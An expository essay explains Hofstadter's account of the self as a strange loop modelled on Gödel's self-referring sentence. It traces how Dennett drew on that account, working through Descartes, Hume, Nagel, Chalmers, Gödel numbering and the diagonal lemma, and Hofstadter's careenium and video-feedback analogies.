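# Hofstadter's strange-loop account of the self and its use in Dennett's theory of consciousness

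## Two questions about the self, and the terms needed to discuss them

Douglas Hofstadter, an American cognitive scientist, holds that what a person calls "I" is a strange loop in the brain. A strange loop is a series of steps in which each step seems to lead up a hierarchy of levels, yet the series ends where it began. Hofstadter modeled it on a sentence from mathematical logic, a sentence of arithmetic that refers to itself. Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher and Hofstadter's friend, drew on this account in his own theory of consciousness, but he described the self as the central character of a story that the brain produces. Both men wanted to explain the self without a soul or any ingredient unknown to physics.

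Hofstadter's and Dennett's work bears on two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is what a self is, which includes what the word "I" picks out, if anything, and what makes a person of sixty the same person as a child of six. The second is why there is something it is like to be a self, such as why a burn hurts and coffee has a taste. A neuroscientist might find the structure that lets human beings think about themselves and still wonder why having it feels like anything. A mouse may well feel pain without having any notion of itself. Hofstadter and Dennett both think the two questions are more closely related than these examples suggest, so a critic who insists on separating them has to some extent already taken a side. But we need the distinction to tell which question a given argument is about.

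### Descartes' substance and Hume's bundle

René Descartes gave the classic statement of the view of the self that both men reject. In *Discourse on Method* (1637), he resolved to treat as false anything he had the least reason to doubt. The senses sometimes deceive, people make mistakes even in simple geometry, and any thought he had while awake could also come to him in a dream. But he had to exist in order to think that everything was false, so he took "I think, therefore I am" as his first principle. He could suppose that he had no body and that there was no world for him to be in, but he could not suppose that he did not exist. He concluded that he was a substance (a thing that has properties and is not itself a property of something else) whose whole nature is to think, and which needs no place or matter to exist.

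That last step does not follow. A person can be certain that the evening star is shining and doubt whether Venus is, though they are the same planet, and in the same way Descartes might have been a body without knowing it. He gave a fuller argument in the sixth of his *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641). He reasoned that God can produce anything that Descartes clearly and distinctly conceives. If Descartes can clearly conceive one thing apart from another, God could make them exist apart, so they are different things. He has a clear idea of himself as something that thinks and takes up no space, and a clear idea of body as something that takes up space and does not think. He concluded that he is distinct from his body and could exist without it. This argument depends on whether his idea of himself is complete. If thinking is something that certain bodies do, his idea was clear but incomplete,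 because it left out that fact.

Descartes made two further claims in the *Meditations* that bear on the view Hofstadter and Dennett opposed. First, he held that imagining and perceiving must belong to some intelligent substance, because he could conceive of himself without them but not of them without a self to have them. On this view, thoughts need a thinker in addition to the thoughts themselves. Second, he denied that he sat in his body like a pilot in a ship. A pilot learns of damage by looking at it, but Descartes felt pain when his body was harmed, and he inferred that mind and body are closely united. His position is therefore less crude than the picture of a little man in the head, although he still treated the self as a separate thing.

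In *Of personal identity*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), the Scottish philosopher David Hume reported that he had looked for the self and could not find it. He first argued that every real idea comes from some impression, meaning something felt or perceived. People suppose that the self stays the same throughout a life, so the impression behind the idea would have to stay the same too. But no impression does. Pain gives way to pleasure and grief to joy, and they never all exist together. Whenever Hume looked into what he called himself, he found some particular perception, such as heat, cold, love or hatred. He wrote, "I never can catch myself at any time without a perception", and added that he might truly be said not to exist during sound sleep, when his perceptions stopped. He concluded that human beings in general are "nothing but a bundle or collection of different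 perceptions". He compared the mind to a theatre in which perceptions come and go, but warned that the comparison could mislead, because there is only the succession of perceptions and nobody has any notion of a place where they appear.

If that is right, almost everyone is mistaken about the self, and Hume spent most of the section explaining why. People call a ship the same ship after carpenters have replaced much of it. They call an oak the same tree it was as a small plant, though no particle of the original remains. Hume thought the mind moves so easily from each stage to the next that it mistakes a series of related things for one unchanging thing. Perceptions form such a series. They are related by resemblance, since a remembered perception resembles the original, and by cause and effect, since one thought brings on another. To justify the mistake, people then invent something constant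 behind the series and call it soul, self, or substance. Hume called the resulting identity "fictitious", but he treated the relations between perceptions as real, at least in whatever sense causes are. He likened the soul to a republic, which can change its members and even its laws and still count as the same republic because its parts go on governing and replacing one another.

Hume's report is weak evidence against Descartes. It describes one man's introspection, and Hume allowed, probably with some irony, that another man might find something simple and lasting in himself. We would also expect Hume to find no self among his perceptions if the self were whatever does the looking. His strategy has lasted better. He tried to explain why people believe in a single enduring self without assuming that there is one. Dennett's *The Self as a Center of Narrative Gravity*, which grew out of a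 1983 symposium, ends by quoting Hume's report at length. But a bundle of perceptions is not enough for Dennett's purposes or Hofstadter's. Perceptions that resemble and cause one another do not yet add up to something that can say "I", make a promise and feel bound by it the following week, so each man had to say what further organisation the bundle needs.

### Subjective character and the hard problem

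Hume took perceptions such as heat and grief for granted and asked whether anything owns them. He did not ask why they feel like something. The American philosopher Thomas Nagel gave that question its standard wording in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974). He wrote that an organism has conscious mental states exactly when "there is something that it is like to be that organism", and that it must be like something *for* the organism. He called this the subjective character of experience.

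Nagel explains in a footnote that "what it is like" means how things are for the subject, not what an experience resembles. Most bats navigate by sonar, sending out rapid high-pitched shrieks and detecting the echoes, and humans have no sense that works this way. If bats have experience at all, there is something it is like for a bat to perceive by sonar, whether or not any human can imagine it.

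This definition doesn't mention a self. Nagel said explicitly that animals without language or thought, which have no beliefs about their own experiences, can still have experiences. On his usage, a creature can have subjective character without having a concept of itself. It is harder to say whether it needs some more primitive kind of self, because the definition refers to how things are *for* someone, and several of the theories that descend from Hofstadter's work rely on the word "for".

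The name "hard problem" comes from the philosopher David Chalmers, who wrote his doctorate under Hofstadter. In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers (1995) first set aside what he called the easy problems. These include explaining how a system tells stimuli apart and reacts to them, how it gains access to its own internal states and reports them, how it focuses attention, and what distinguishes waking from sleep. He guessed that the details would take a century or two to work out, but he called these problems easy because each concerns the performance of a function, and scientists know in outline how to explain a function by specifying a mechanism that performs it. By "function" he meant any causal role in producing behaviour, whether or not anyone designed it. The hard problem is to explain why experience accompanies the performance of all these functions.

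Chalmers classed the self-concept among the easy problems, along with the ability to report one's mental states. He wrote that the biologist Gerald Edelman's theory of "Neural Darwinism" addresses the self-concept but does not explain why there should also be experience. On this classification, a complete and correct theory of how a brain comes to represent itself would solve one of the most interesting easy problems but leave experience unexplained. Hofstadter and Dennett do not accept the classification, and Chalmers counted Dennett among those who deny that anything remains to be explained once the functions are accounted for.

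### Levels of description

Hofstadter's case depends on the idea that one and the same thing can have several correct descriptions, at different levels. Take the air in an ordinary living room. A person can describe it by its temperature, pressure and volume. A physicist could in principle describe it instead as something like 10²⁷ molecules, each with its own position and velocity. These are two levels of description, meaning two sets of terms, one coarse and one fine, each with its own regularities. In this case physics connects them exactly, at least to a good approximation for air. If *m* is the mass of a molecule and *v* its speed, then

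average of ½*mv*² = (3/2)*kT*

where *T* is the temperature in kelvins and *k* is a fixed number known as Boltzmann's constant. Heating the room means raising the average energy with which its molecules move about. A single molecule has a speed but no temperature in this sense, and an enormous number of different arrangements of molecules share the same temperature. Nobody thinks that the temperature is an extra substance in the room alongside the molecules.

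In *I Am a Strange Loop*, Hofstadter draws two lessons from the gas example. The behaviour of the molecules explains the behaviour of the gas. But anyone who wants to understand the gas can ignore the molecules and talk about temperature and pressure, and usually must, because a text with one equation for every molecule would not help anyone understand it. Discarding almost all the information makes the gas comprehensible. He regards higher-level forces as ways of describing complicated patterns that the basic forces of physics produce.

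He then applies this to the brain. At the fine level, neurotransmitters cross synapses and groups of cells fire together. At the coarse level, people make choices, commit errors and are reminded of things. Hofstadter calls the study of the coarse level "thinkodynamics", by analogy with thermodynamics. He concedes that going from molecules to temperature takes a single jump, while the brain has many levels in between, which makes it very hard to see how the firing of neurons amounts to, say, a professor's decision to put a book back on a shelf. Another difference seems at least as important. Physicists have the equation that links molecular motion to temperature, but nobody has anything comparable linking neurons to a belief, let alone to a self. For the present, the analogy shows what kind of explanation Hofstadter is hoping for.

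### What physicalists and functionalists hold

Physicalism, as Nagel summarized it, holds that mental states are states of the body and mental events are physical events. A physicalist therefore rejects Descartes' separate mental substance, but can still describe the mind without mentioning neurons, just as someone who believes in molecules can still talk about temperature. Nagel argued that nobody yet has a conception of how physicalism could be true, but he did not call it false.

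Functionalists hold that a state's causal role makes it the mental state it is. Bodily damage, for instance, typically causes pain, which in turn causes wincing, distraction and a wish for it to stop. On this view, any state that plays that role is pain, and the material that plays it could in principle differ from one creature to another. Physicalism and functionalism often go together but are separate claims. A physicalist could insist that only living nerve tissue can feel pain, and a functionalist could allow that a nonphysical being, such as a ghost, would be in pain if it existed and its states had the right causes and effects.

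Hofstadter combines physicalism with a strongly functionalist outlook. He compares the role of the brain's physical make-up in explaining consciousness to the role of air molecules' chemistry in explaining the sensation of music. Physics Today's review of *I Am a Strange Loop* criticizes this approach, objecting that the book cites no serious laboratory experiment and makes no effort to show how a brain could sustain a strange loop. A functionalist can reply that the pattern matters and the material does not, which is a fair point about what a self is. But if selves are patterns of a certain kind, someone still has to provide evidence that brains contain those patterns.

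### Hofstadter and Dennett

Hofstadter, born in 1945, took his doctorate in physics and has spent most of his career at Indiana University. He first set out the strange-loop account in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), which won a Pulitzer Prize. He and Dennett then published *The Mind's I* (1981), an anthology of essays and stories about the self, with their own commentaries. It reprints Nagel's essay on bats. Dennett gave the main statement of his theory in *Consciousness Explained* (1991). Hofstadter had long felt that readers enjoyed his first book but missed its central point, and he returned to that point in *I Am a Strange Loop* (2007). Dennett's last large book on the mind was *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017). He died in April 2024.

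Hofstadter holds that a self is a pattern in the brain, built from the brain's concepts, that represents the creature whose brain it is and feeds back into what that brain does. Dennett holds that a self is an abstract object around which the story of a person's life coheres. In his view, it is no more a physical part of the brain than a centre of gravity is a physical part of a chair.

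## Gödel's self-referring sentence as the model for a strange loop

Hofstadter took the idea of a pattern that represents itself from a proof that the Austrian logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The proof concerns formal systems, each of which has a fixed stock of signs, some starting formulas called axioms, and rules for deriving new formulas from old ones. The rules are mechanical. For example, one might let someone who has derived "P or Q" write down "Q or P", and a person could follow it without knowing what "or" means. A proof in such a system is a finite list of formulas, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. A system proves a formula if some such list ends with it.

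Gödel worked with a variant of the system in *Principia Mathematica* (1910–1913), three volumes in which Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead tried to derive mathematics from logic. Russell wanted to keep self-reference out because it had led to paradoxes. In 1904 an Oxford librarian, G. G. Berry, had thought of the smallest whole number that nobody can describe in English in fewer than thirty syllables. But those words, starting from "the smallest", describe the number in only twenty-five syllables. Russell therefore sorted descriptions into levels and allowed each to refer only to things on lower levels. In Hofstadter's account, no set in the resulting system could contain itself and no sentence could be about itself.

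### Turning formulas into numbers

Gödel got around the ban by giving every formula a number. First he assigned a small number to each sign. It doesn't matter which, so let "0" have the number 1 and "=" the number 2. The formula "0=0" then corresponds to the sequence 1, 2, 1. To pack this sequence into a single number, take the first three primes and use the members of the sequence as exponents:

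2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 2 × 9 × 5 = 90

So 90 is the code, or Gödel number, of "0=0". Anyone can recover the formula from the code, because every whole number above 1 factors into primes in exactly one way. Factoring 90 gives the exponents 1, 2 and 1, which stand for "0", "=" and "0". Other assignments of numbers to symbols work equally well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering*, for example, assigns 5 to "=", so its code for the same formula is 2,430.

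Facts about formulas now have counterparts among numbers. The string "0=" has the code 2¹ × 3² = 18, and "=0" has the code 2² × 3¹ = 12. Neither string is grammatical, so 18 and 12 lack the property of coding a grammatical formula, which 90 (the code for "0=0") has. A mathematician who had never heard of formulas could define this odd property by arithmetic alone and study it, much as people study primes.

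The same trick works for proofs. A proof is a list of formulas, so each line has a code, and a proof whose three lines have the codes *a*, *b* and *c* can have the code 2ᵃ × 3ᵇ × 5ᶜ. If "0=0" happened to be an axiom, it would count as a one-line proof of itself, with the code 2⁹⁰, a number of 28 digits. Each rule for deriving formulas corresponds to a calculation on their codes. Gödel could therefore write down an arithmetical relation, Prf(*x*, *y*), that holds exactly when *x* is the code of a proof of the formula with code *y*. He could then define provability:

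Prov(*y*) means that there is some number *x* such that Prf(*x*, *y*).

The claim that "0=0" is provable has now become Prov(90), a statement about the number 90, like the statement that 90 is the sum of two squares (81 + 9). A system that can express enough arithmetic can express both.

Anyone can settle whether Prf holds between two particular numbers by factoring and checking. Prov is harder to settle. A person could try *x* = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and would eventually find a proof if one existed, but would search forever if none did.

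### A sentence that describes itself

A formula cannot refer to itself by containing its own code, because the code is always too long to fit. The system writes a number as a zero followed by that many successor marks, so 90 takes ninety marks, while the formula with code 90 has only three signs. But a formula can contain a short description of its code, just as "nine to the ninth power" describes a number of nine digits.

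The philosopher W. V. O. Quine found a way to do something similar in English, and Hofstadter uses it to explain Gödel. Take the fragment "makes a sentence when it follows its own quotation". It has no subject. Now supply one by putting the fragment, in quotation marks, in front of itself:

"Makes a sentence when it follows its own quotation" makes a sentence when it follows its own quotation.

The sentence just displayed is about whatever results from putting the fragment after its own quotation. That result is the sentence itself, so it refers to itself without using the words "this sentence".

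The arithmetical version is the diagonal lemma. Let φ(*x*) be any formula with a single gap, marked by *x*, that a number can fill. The lemma states that there is then a sentence ψ for which the system proves

ψ ↔ φ(code of ψ)

where the double arrow means that the two sides are either both true or both false. To prove it, write sub(*n*) for the result of the following operation: take the formula whose code is *n*, put the number *n* itself into its gap, and find the code of what results. This is a mechanical operation on numbers, so arithmetic can express it. Next, form the formula φ(sub(*x*)). It has some code, *k*. Put *k* into its gap to get φ(sub(*k*)), and call that sentence ψ.

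The formula with code *k* is φ(sub(*x*)), and replacing *x* with *k* gives ψ. So sub(*k*) is the code of ψ, and ψ is the claim that its own code has the property φ. In Quine's example, the fragment corresponds to φ(sub(*x*)) and the quotation to *k*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Diagonalization Lemma* gives the same proof with a longer formula, because the basic language of arithmetic has no sign for sub.

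The lemma holds for every φ, so it holds for "not provable". That choice yields a sentence G, the Gödel sentence of the system, such that the system proves

G ↔ not Prov(code of G)

### Why the system can neither prove nor refute the sentence

Suppose first that the system, which we can call F, proves G. Then some number codes a proof of G. Checking that it does is a finite calculation that F can reproduce, so F also proves Prov(code of G). But F proves the equivalence above, and from that and G it can derive the negation of Prov(code of G). F would then prove both a statement and its negation, which would make it inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it does not prove G.

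Showing that F cannot refute G, meaning prove not-G, takes more work. Suppose F is consistent and proves not-G. By the equivalence, F then proves that some number codes a proof of G. But no number does, as the previous paragraph showed, and F can prove that 1 does not, that 2 does not, and so on for every number. F would then prove that such a number exists while ruling out each candidate. This is strange, but it isn't a contradiction in the logician's sense, because F never proves both a statement and its negation.

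To exclude this case, we need a further condition, 1-consistency. Roughly, F must not prove any false statement of the form "there is a number such that...", where a calculation can settle whether a given number qualifies. This is a special case of ω-consistency, the condition Gödel used. Consistency alone does not guarantee 1-consistency. If F is consistent, it cannot prove G, so adding not-G to its axioms produces another consistent system. But the new system proves the false statement that a proof of G in F exists.

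In 1936 the American logician J. Barkley Rosser showed how to do without the extra condition by using a different sentence. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* describes, he counted a formula as provable only if it has a proof and no proof of its negation has a smaller code. Applying the diagonal lemma to the negation of this modified notion gives a sentence that a consistent system can neither prove nor refute.

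If F is consistent, no number codes a proof of G, which is all G requires to be true. People therefore often call G "true but unprovable", meaning unprovable in F. Adding G to the axioms of F makes it provable in one line, but the new system will have a Gödel sentence of its own.

Hofstadter, like many others, paraphrases Gödel's sentence G as "I am unprovable". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy advises caution about this, because the diagonal lemma guarantees only that G and the statement that G is unprovable have the same truth value, not that they mean the same thing. "Snow is white" and "two is even" are also both true, but neither is about the other. Gödel's construction does provide a closer link, since G contains a description of a particular number, which is G's own code. But that number stands for G only under a coding that a logician chose.

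Hofstadter replies that the signs of *Principia Mathematica* have no meaning in themselves. Russell could read them as statements about numbers only by pairing "0" with zero, "+" with addition and so on. Gödel found a second pairing, built on the first, under which some of the same formulas are statements about formulas. If a systematic correspondence is enough to give the signs their first meaning, Hofstadter sees no reason to call the second less real. This seems right for arithmetic, but people do the pairing in both cases, and a theory of the self can't rely on someone outside the brain to interpret what happens inside it.

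### What makes a loop strange

In *I Am a Strange Loop*, Hofstadter sums up a strange loop as "a paradoxical level-crossing feedback loop". It is an abstract loop, not a physical circuit, and it seems to climb through levels of abstraction or structure before returning to its start. A system of levels with such a loop is a tangled hierarchy, because no level is clearly the top or bottom.

A loop is strange only if it breaks an order that seemed firm, so Hofstadter excludes many loops. He once joined a ring of eleven people, each sitting on the lap of the next. Every lap was a step up and the ring still closed, but he did not count it as a real paradox because people can physically do it. He also excludes a television camera pointed at its own screen, which produces images of screens within screens. Nobody had reason to think that a camera must rank above what it films, and the apparently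 infinite series of images is finite.

*Douglas Hofstadter's Gödelian Philosophy of Mind* (Nenu, 2022) offers the liar sentence, "This sentence is not true", as an example of a genuine strange loop. If the sentence is true, then things are as it describes, so it is not true. If it is not true, then things are again as it describes, so it is true. Calling it neither true nor false does not help, because a sentence that is neither is not true, and the argument starts again. The sentence seems to break a firm order, since a claim about whether a sentence is true normally belongs one level above that sentence. But it is at best a disputed case, because some would doubt that it states anything at all. Hofstadter rejects Berry's number as a genuine strange loop on a related ground, that English is too vague to settle which phrases count as describing a number.

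In *Drawing Hands*, a 1948 lithograph by the Dutch artist M. C. Escher, a right hand draws a left hand, which is drawing the right hand. An artist, who moves, has three dimensions and chooses what to draw, is ordinarily a level above the flat, still image. In the picture, each hand is a level above the other. Hofstadter writes that this would be a perfect strange loop, except that it is fake. Neither hand actually draws anything. Escher drew both, and the paradox disappears once the viewer remembers this. Since neither hand drew him, he belongs to what Hofstadter calls an inviolate level, which supports the tangle but is not caught up in it.

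The levels in the Gödel sentence, G, are numbers, statements about numbers, and statements about which of those statements a system can prove. Each appears to lie above the one before, but Gödel's coding turns claims on the third level back into statements about numbers, and one of these, G, concerns its own provability. The arithmetic is correct, so the loop closes without a trick like Escher's. It also closes without contradiction. The liar sentence leads to a contradiction because it concerns truth, whereas G concerns provability, and a sentence can be true without being provable. So when Hofstadter calls strange loops paradoxical, he must mean that a system turns back on itself across a boundary that people thought it could not cross, not that it contradicts itself. He adds that the loop doesn't need the word "not", since a sentence equivalent to its own provability would make just as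 strange a loop.

A loop can be real even when an inviolate level supports it, as long as the relation that links its levels actually holds. The axioms and rules of *Principia Mathematica* are untouched by Gödel's loop, since they stay the same whatever G means. In Escher's picture the linking relation is drawing, and neither hand really draws the other, so its loop is only apparent. Gödel's loop depends instead on reference by way of a code, and given the code, G really does describe its own number.

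This matters because Hofstadter thinks the brain also has an inviolate level. In a passage of *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that Nenu quotes, the tangled hierarchy exists only among the brain's concepts, and the neurons beneath form a "simple" tangle. People cannot observe their own neurons, so their thoughts seem to have nothing beneath them. Nenu concludes that the loop in the brain is only apparent, like Escher's. But in *I Am a Strange Loop* Hofstadter is glad that some strange loops are not illusions, because he believes that selves are strange loops and would otherwise be illusions too. The two positions are compatible if a loop can rest on neurons and still be real, as the test above allows. We would then need to know which relation closes the loop in the brain, and whether that relation holds.

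### Why Hofstadter saw a model for the brain

Hofstadter first planned to call *Gödel, Escher, Bach* "Gödel's Theorem and the Human Brain". He was struck that Gödel had found self-reference in a system that Russell and Whitehead had designed to exclude it. They had left out words that point back to the speaker or the message, such as "this" and "I". The system consisted of signs that anyone could manipulate without understanding them, yet self-reference arose in it without any special ingredient. Hofstadter saw a parallel with the way selves arise in brains made of inanimate matter, and thought he had found the secret of the sense of "I".

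Hofstadter argues that self-reference turned up in arithmetic because whole numbers can mirror patterns of any kind. Once a system can represent arbitrary patterns, he says, nothing prevents it from representing the patterns in its own workings. Results in logic lend this some support. Theories of arithmetic with only addition, or only multiplication, are too weak for Gödel's argument, and logicians have shown that they are complete, which means that they prove or refute every sentence in their language. Arithmetic with both operations is incomplete. But no simple measure of richness determines whether a system is incomplete. The Polish logician Alfred Tarski showed that the standard elementary theory of the real numbers, which has both operations, is also complete, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Gödel's argument requires a system that can encode its own formulas and proofs,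 and whether a brain can do this is an empirical question.

Hofstadter never claimed that Gödel's theorem applies to brains. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* he warned against expecting such a delicate result to hold unchanged in a completely different area. Nenu gives several reasons why it could not. The brain activity that stands for a concept has blurred edges, overlaps with other such activity and comes in degrees, while a formula is exact. A formal system has infinitely many self-referring sentences, none more central than the rest, but each brain is supposed to have one self. Unlike a Gödel sentence, a self also changes throughout life and ends with death.

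The loops may also differ in structure. Klaas Landsman, who reviewed Hofstadter's book for Physics Today, points out that Gödel's loop closes when the highest level of description refers to the lowest, the formulas of the system. In Hofstadter's account of the brain, high-level patterns refer to other high-level patterns, as when people think about their own thoughts, which they did for thousands of years before anyone knew that neurons existed.

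Hofstadter offers only an analogy, and these points don't refute it, but they do limit what he can borrow from Gödel's proof. Gödel's work shows that self-reference can arise unplanned from meaningless parts, which removes one reason to think a self must be something more than its parts. It doesn't explain how a brain comes to have a self. Nenu observes that Hofstadter gave no instructions for constructing a self out of neurons, whereas Gödel gave instructions for constructing his sentence.

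## Hofstadter's account: the self as a pattern that represents itself

Gödel constructed his sentence deliberately, one definition at a time, but Hofstadter has to explain how a self could form in a brain without anybody planning it. He starts with animals that have no self and only need to stay alive.

### Symbols and the careenium

An animal that can sort events into kinds, such as food and danger, reacts better than one that can't. Hofstadter holds that brains evolved patterns of activity that do this sorting, and he calls these patterns symbols. A person's Eiffel Tower symbol is whatever structure in her brain becomes active when she sees the Eiffel Tower or thinks about it. People also have symbols for actions, such as kicking, and for relations, such as "between". Most of a person's symbols are inactive most of the time.

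For Hofstadter, perception is the process by which a flood of signals activates a few symbols. When a traveller in an airport walks past a bakery stall, the smell sets off a huge number of tiny events in her nose. Her brain passes signals from stage to stage along a narrowing path, until perhaps only the symbols for "sweet" and "smell" are active, or those for the bakery's name and "nearby". The outcome depends on how hungry she is and what she has smelled before, because her expectations shape signals that travel outward from her symbols. Hofstadter contrasts perception with reception, which is the mere arrival of signals.

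Nobody outside the brain assigns meanings to its symbols the way Gödel assigned his code numbers, so something else has to connect a pattern of firing with the Eiffel Tower. Hofstadter argues that the pattern has its meaning because it stays reliably aligned with the tower. He contrasts this with a French film, *La Femme du boulanger*, in which a straying cat comes home just as a straying wife does. That match is only a joke because nobody expects the cat's adventures to keep matching the wife's, whereas symbols do keep matching events. He accepts that meaning in this sense can arise in any material, even beer cans, if the alignment is reliable. But his answer doesn't fully cover thoughts about absent things. When someone in Tokyo lies in bed thinking about the Eiffel Tower, her symbol is aligned with nothing in the room. Presumably he would say that the symbol keeps a meaning it acquired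 earlier through perception, pictures or talk.

To show how symbols could be made of meaningless parts, Hofstadter imagines the careenium, a frictionless pool table on which a vast number of tiny magnetic marbles rush about. Marbles that collide slowly enough stick together, forming large clusters that gain and lose marbles at their edges. The table's walls bend inward slightly when something touches them from outside, even a breeze. Each bend changes how the nearby marbles bounce, which slowly shifts the nearest clusters. If one cluster always responds in a certain way to breezes, and another to sharp blows, the arrangement of the clusters records what has happened outside the table, although no single marble does.

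In a film of the table shot from far above and played at high speed, the marbles disappear into a grey blur. The clusters, which had looked stationary, move about and trigger one another. An observer who knows what each cluster stands for can follow them as a train of thought, much as the idea of rain brings on the idea of an umbrella. Both descriptions are of the same table, and Hofstadter adds no force beyond the collisions of the marbles. Whether the clusters really push anything is disputed.

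Hofstadter stipulates that the clusters of marbles in the careenium keep tracking the world. The thought experiment therefore shows that meaningful patterns could consist of meaningless parts, but not that marbles or neurons would organise themselves in this way. He attributes the organisation of brains to evolution.

### A symbol for the creature itself

A creature that perceives its surroundings will always find itself among them. Hofstadter thinks it would be very odd, and a threat to the creature's survival, if it could categorise everything except itself. He compares such a creature to a language that kept growing but never acquired words for "word", "say" or "question". He therefore regards self-perception as an ordinary by-product of perception. Even a dog knows that a certain tail is its own, and Hofstadter infers that the dog's brain contains some structure that stands for the dog.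 In humans this structure becomes the self-symbol, the brain's large and growing symbol for the person it belongs to.

Hofstadter models this self-reference with a video camera pointed at the screen that shows its picture. In the 1970s he spent several hours experimenting with such a loop in a Stanford television studio. The set had a shiny metal strip down one side, which appeared in each nested picture like a doorway in a corridor. As he turned the camera towards the middle of the screen, the corridor grew longer, until at a certain angle it suddenly seemed endless. When he accidentally put his hand in front of the lens and took it away, a new pattern appeared that throbbed about once a second, although nothing else in the room was moving. Each picture produced the next, so the effect of one brief movement persisted in the loop.

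Hofstadter uses the term "locking-in" for the process in which a small cause enters a loop and, after many rounds, produces a stable pattern that lasts because every round reproduces it. *A New Journey into Hofstadter's Mind*, a review in Scientific American, describes the reviewer's experiment with a webcam pointed at the screen showing its own picture. A glint of sunlight entered the loop and slowly turned into something like a planet, with red continents and blue seas. If the camera sees only a blank white screen, it keeps producing a blank white picture. Hofstadter concludes that a loop needs material from outside before it can have any character of its own, and he thinks the same is true of a self.

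The video feedback model leaves out perception. The camera receives dots of light and the screen displays them, but nothing in the equipment sorts the picture into kinds of thing. A swirl may look like a galaxy to a person watching, but the system has no category for galaxies, screens, or itself. Video feedback shows how a pattern can keep itself going, but Hofstadter needs symbols to explain how a pattern could represent itself.

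### How the self-symbol grows

Hofstadter thinks that humans differ from other animals because they can form new categories without limit. A child who has the concepts "mother", "father" and "either/or" can form the concept "parent", and from that "grandmother", meaning the mother of a parent. Each new concept can be used to form others. The self-symbol grows by taking in these concepts, so a person can come to think of herself as a grandmother, a bad loser or somebody who nearly became a doctor.

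Hofstadter doubts that a newborn baby has more than a trace of a self. The symbol for the self starts with the parts of the body. Rewards and punishments then add notions of good and bad, guilt and pride, and the child begins to think of herself as something that can decide. She also learns about herself from her actions. Each time she throws a basketball at a hoop, countless events in her fingers, the air and the rim determine whether it goes in. She perceives none of these events, but after hundreds of throws she has a rough summary of them all, such as "I'm not much good at this".

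Memory extends the symbol in time. People recall particular episodes from decades earlier, and Hofstadter names two counterparts of this ability. A person's "episodic projectory" contains what she expects, hopes and fears will happen to her. Her "episodic subjunctory" contains what might have happened but did not, such as the accident she would have had if she had left home a minute sooner.

Other people's reactions supply much of the rest of a person's self-image. When Hofstadter was about six, he stood up in class, said he could smile just like Hopalong Cassidy, a cowboy hero of the time, and then did it. He can hardly remember how the class reacted, but he is sure that the reaction helped to form him. People try out jokes, clothes and small lies, notice how others respond, and revise their idea of themselves. He writes, "I indirectly perceive myself through my effect on others". According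 to Nenu, this social side of the account is new in the 2007 book and doesn't appear in *Gödel, Escher, Bach*.

Language helps to stabilize the self-symbol. A child hears others call her "you" and describe her as shy or funny, and she copies their way of talking and says "I" before she has a clear idea of what the word refers to. Over the years, the self-symbol changes less and less. Hofstadter compares this to a microphone placed too near its own loudspeaker, where almost any sound becomes a screech at the same pitch. The comparison captures the stability of a self but not its individuality, because different sounds in a given room lead to the same screech, while he thinks different experiences lead to different selves. His video patterns capture individuality better because they vary with what enters the loop.

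Hofstadter supposes that the self-symbol is spread throughout the brain, because it has to include so much about so many things, so a surgeon could not cut it out.

### A telephone call at every level

Suppose Ruth walks past a bakery and decides to phone her friend Paul. Hofstadter's account applies to this example at every level, though it is not his own.

At the lowest level, molecules drift out of the bakery and bind to receptors in Ruth's nose. Receptor cells fire, and other neurons fire in turn as chemicals cross the gaps between them. Each of these events follows from earlier ones by physics and chemistry. A complete list of them would contain no mention of Paul or telephones.

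At the level of symbols, the smell activates Ruth's symbol for "cinnamon". This brings back a breakfast last month when Paul told her that his father was ill, which activates her symbols for Paul, his father and the hospital. Ruth is also in the memory, because she promised to phone Paul and forgot. Her self-symbol is now active along with "promise", and the combination is uncomfortable because she thinks of herself as a loyal friend. She imagines Paul being cool towards her next week, thinks of how easily she could have phoned the same evening, and then takes out her phone.

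One correct explanation of why her thumb moved is that nerve endings released a chemical onto certain muscle fibres, but that doesn't help somebody who wants to know why she phoned Paul and not her dentist. Hofstadter makes the same point about an imaginary neuron in his own brain that never fires while he listens to a certain piece of music. One explanation is that the neurons feeding into it never fire together, and another is that he doesn't care for the style of Fats Domino. He considers both explanations correct but only the second informative.

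Paul answers and says he knew she would ring. His voice reaches Ruth's ears as vibrations and her brain as a mass of signals. The signals activate a few symbols, which amount to "he trusts me". Her self-symbol changes slightly. She now thinks of herself a little more firmly as a person who keeps her promises in the end, and her next decision will start from this changed view.

### Why the loop is strange

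A person decides, acts, learns the result and decides again as a slightly changed person. This is a loop, but a thermostat also acts, receives feedback and acts again, and Hofstadter doesn't count it as a strange loop. He opens his fourteenth chapter by asking where the paradox lies in the human case, and answers that human beings combine an ability with an inability.

Hofstadter argues that people can represent themselves because they can think, by which he means that they have a sufficiently large repertoire of symbols. People can extend this repertoire without limit, so he thinks that, like the whole numbers in Gödel's proof, it can represent patterns of any kind, including the people who have it. A person's feedback loop therefore passes through a concept of that person, while a thermostat responds to its own effect on the room without any concept of a thermostat.

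People cannot perceive anything in their own brains below the level of symbols. Somebody watching video feedback knows that the swirls are only dots on a screen, and so doesn't think they want anything. Nobody has a comparable view of their own neurons. Hofstadter illustrates this with a careenium that perceives itself. It would perceive itself through its clusters, as it perceives everything else, so it would find ideas and wishes but never suspect that there were marbles. It would sincerely report that its ideas alone drove it.

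Ruth can represent herself but can't perceive her neurons, so her "I" is the only candidate she has for the cause of her call. This is why the "I" seems to push matter around. Physically, many small events add up to a decision and a movement. But to Ruth, it seems that an "I" without weight or location decides something and an arm weighing several kilograms rises. Hofstadter finds this apparent reversal, in which the abstract moves the concrete, paradoxical.

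Hofstadter's definition of a strange loop requires every step to seem to lead upward, and this loop fits it only loosely. Perception leads up from signals to symbols, and he says this upward leap makes the loop strange. But action leads back down, from symbols to muscles. His case for calling the loop strange therefore rests mainly on the apparent reversal of cause and effect, and less on the route the signals take.

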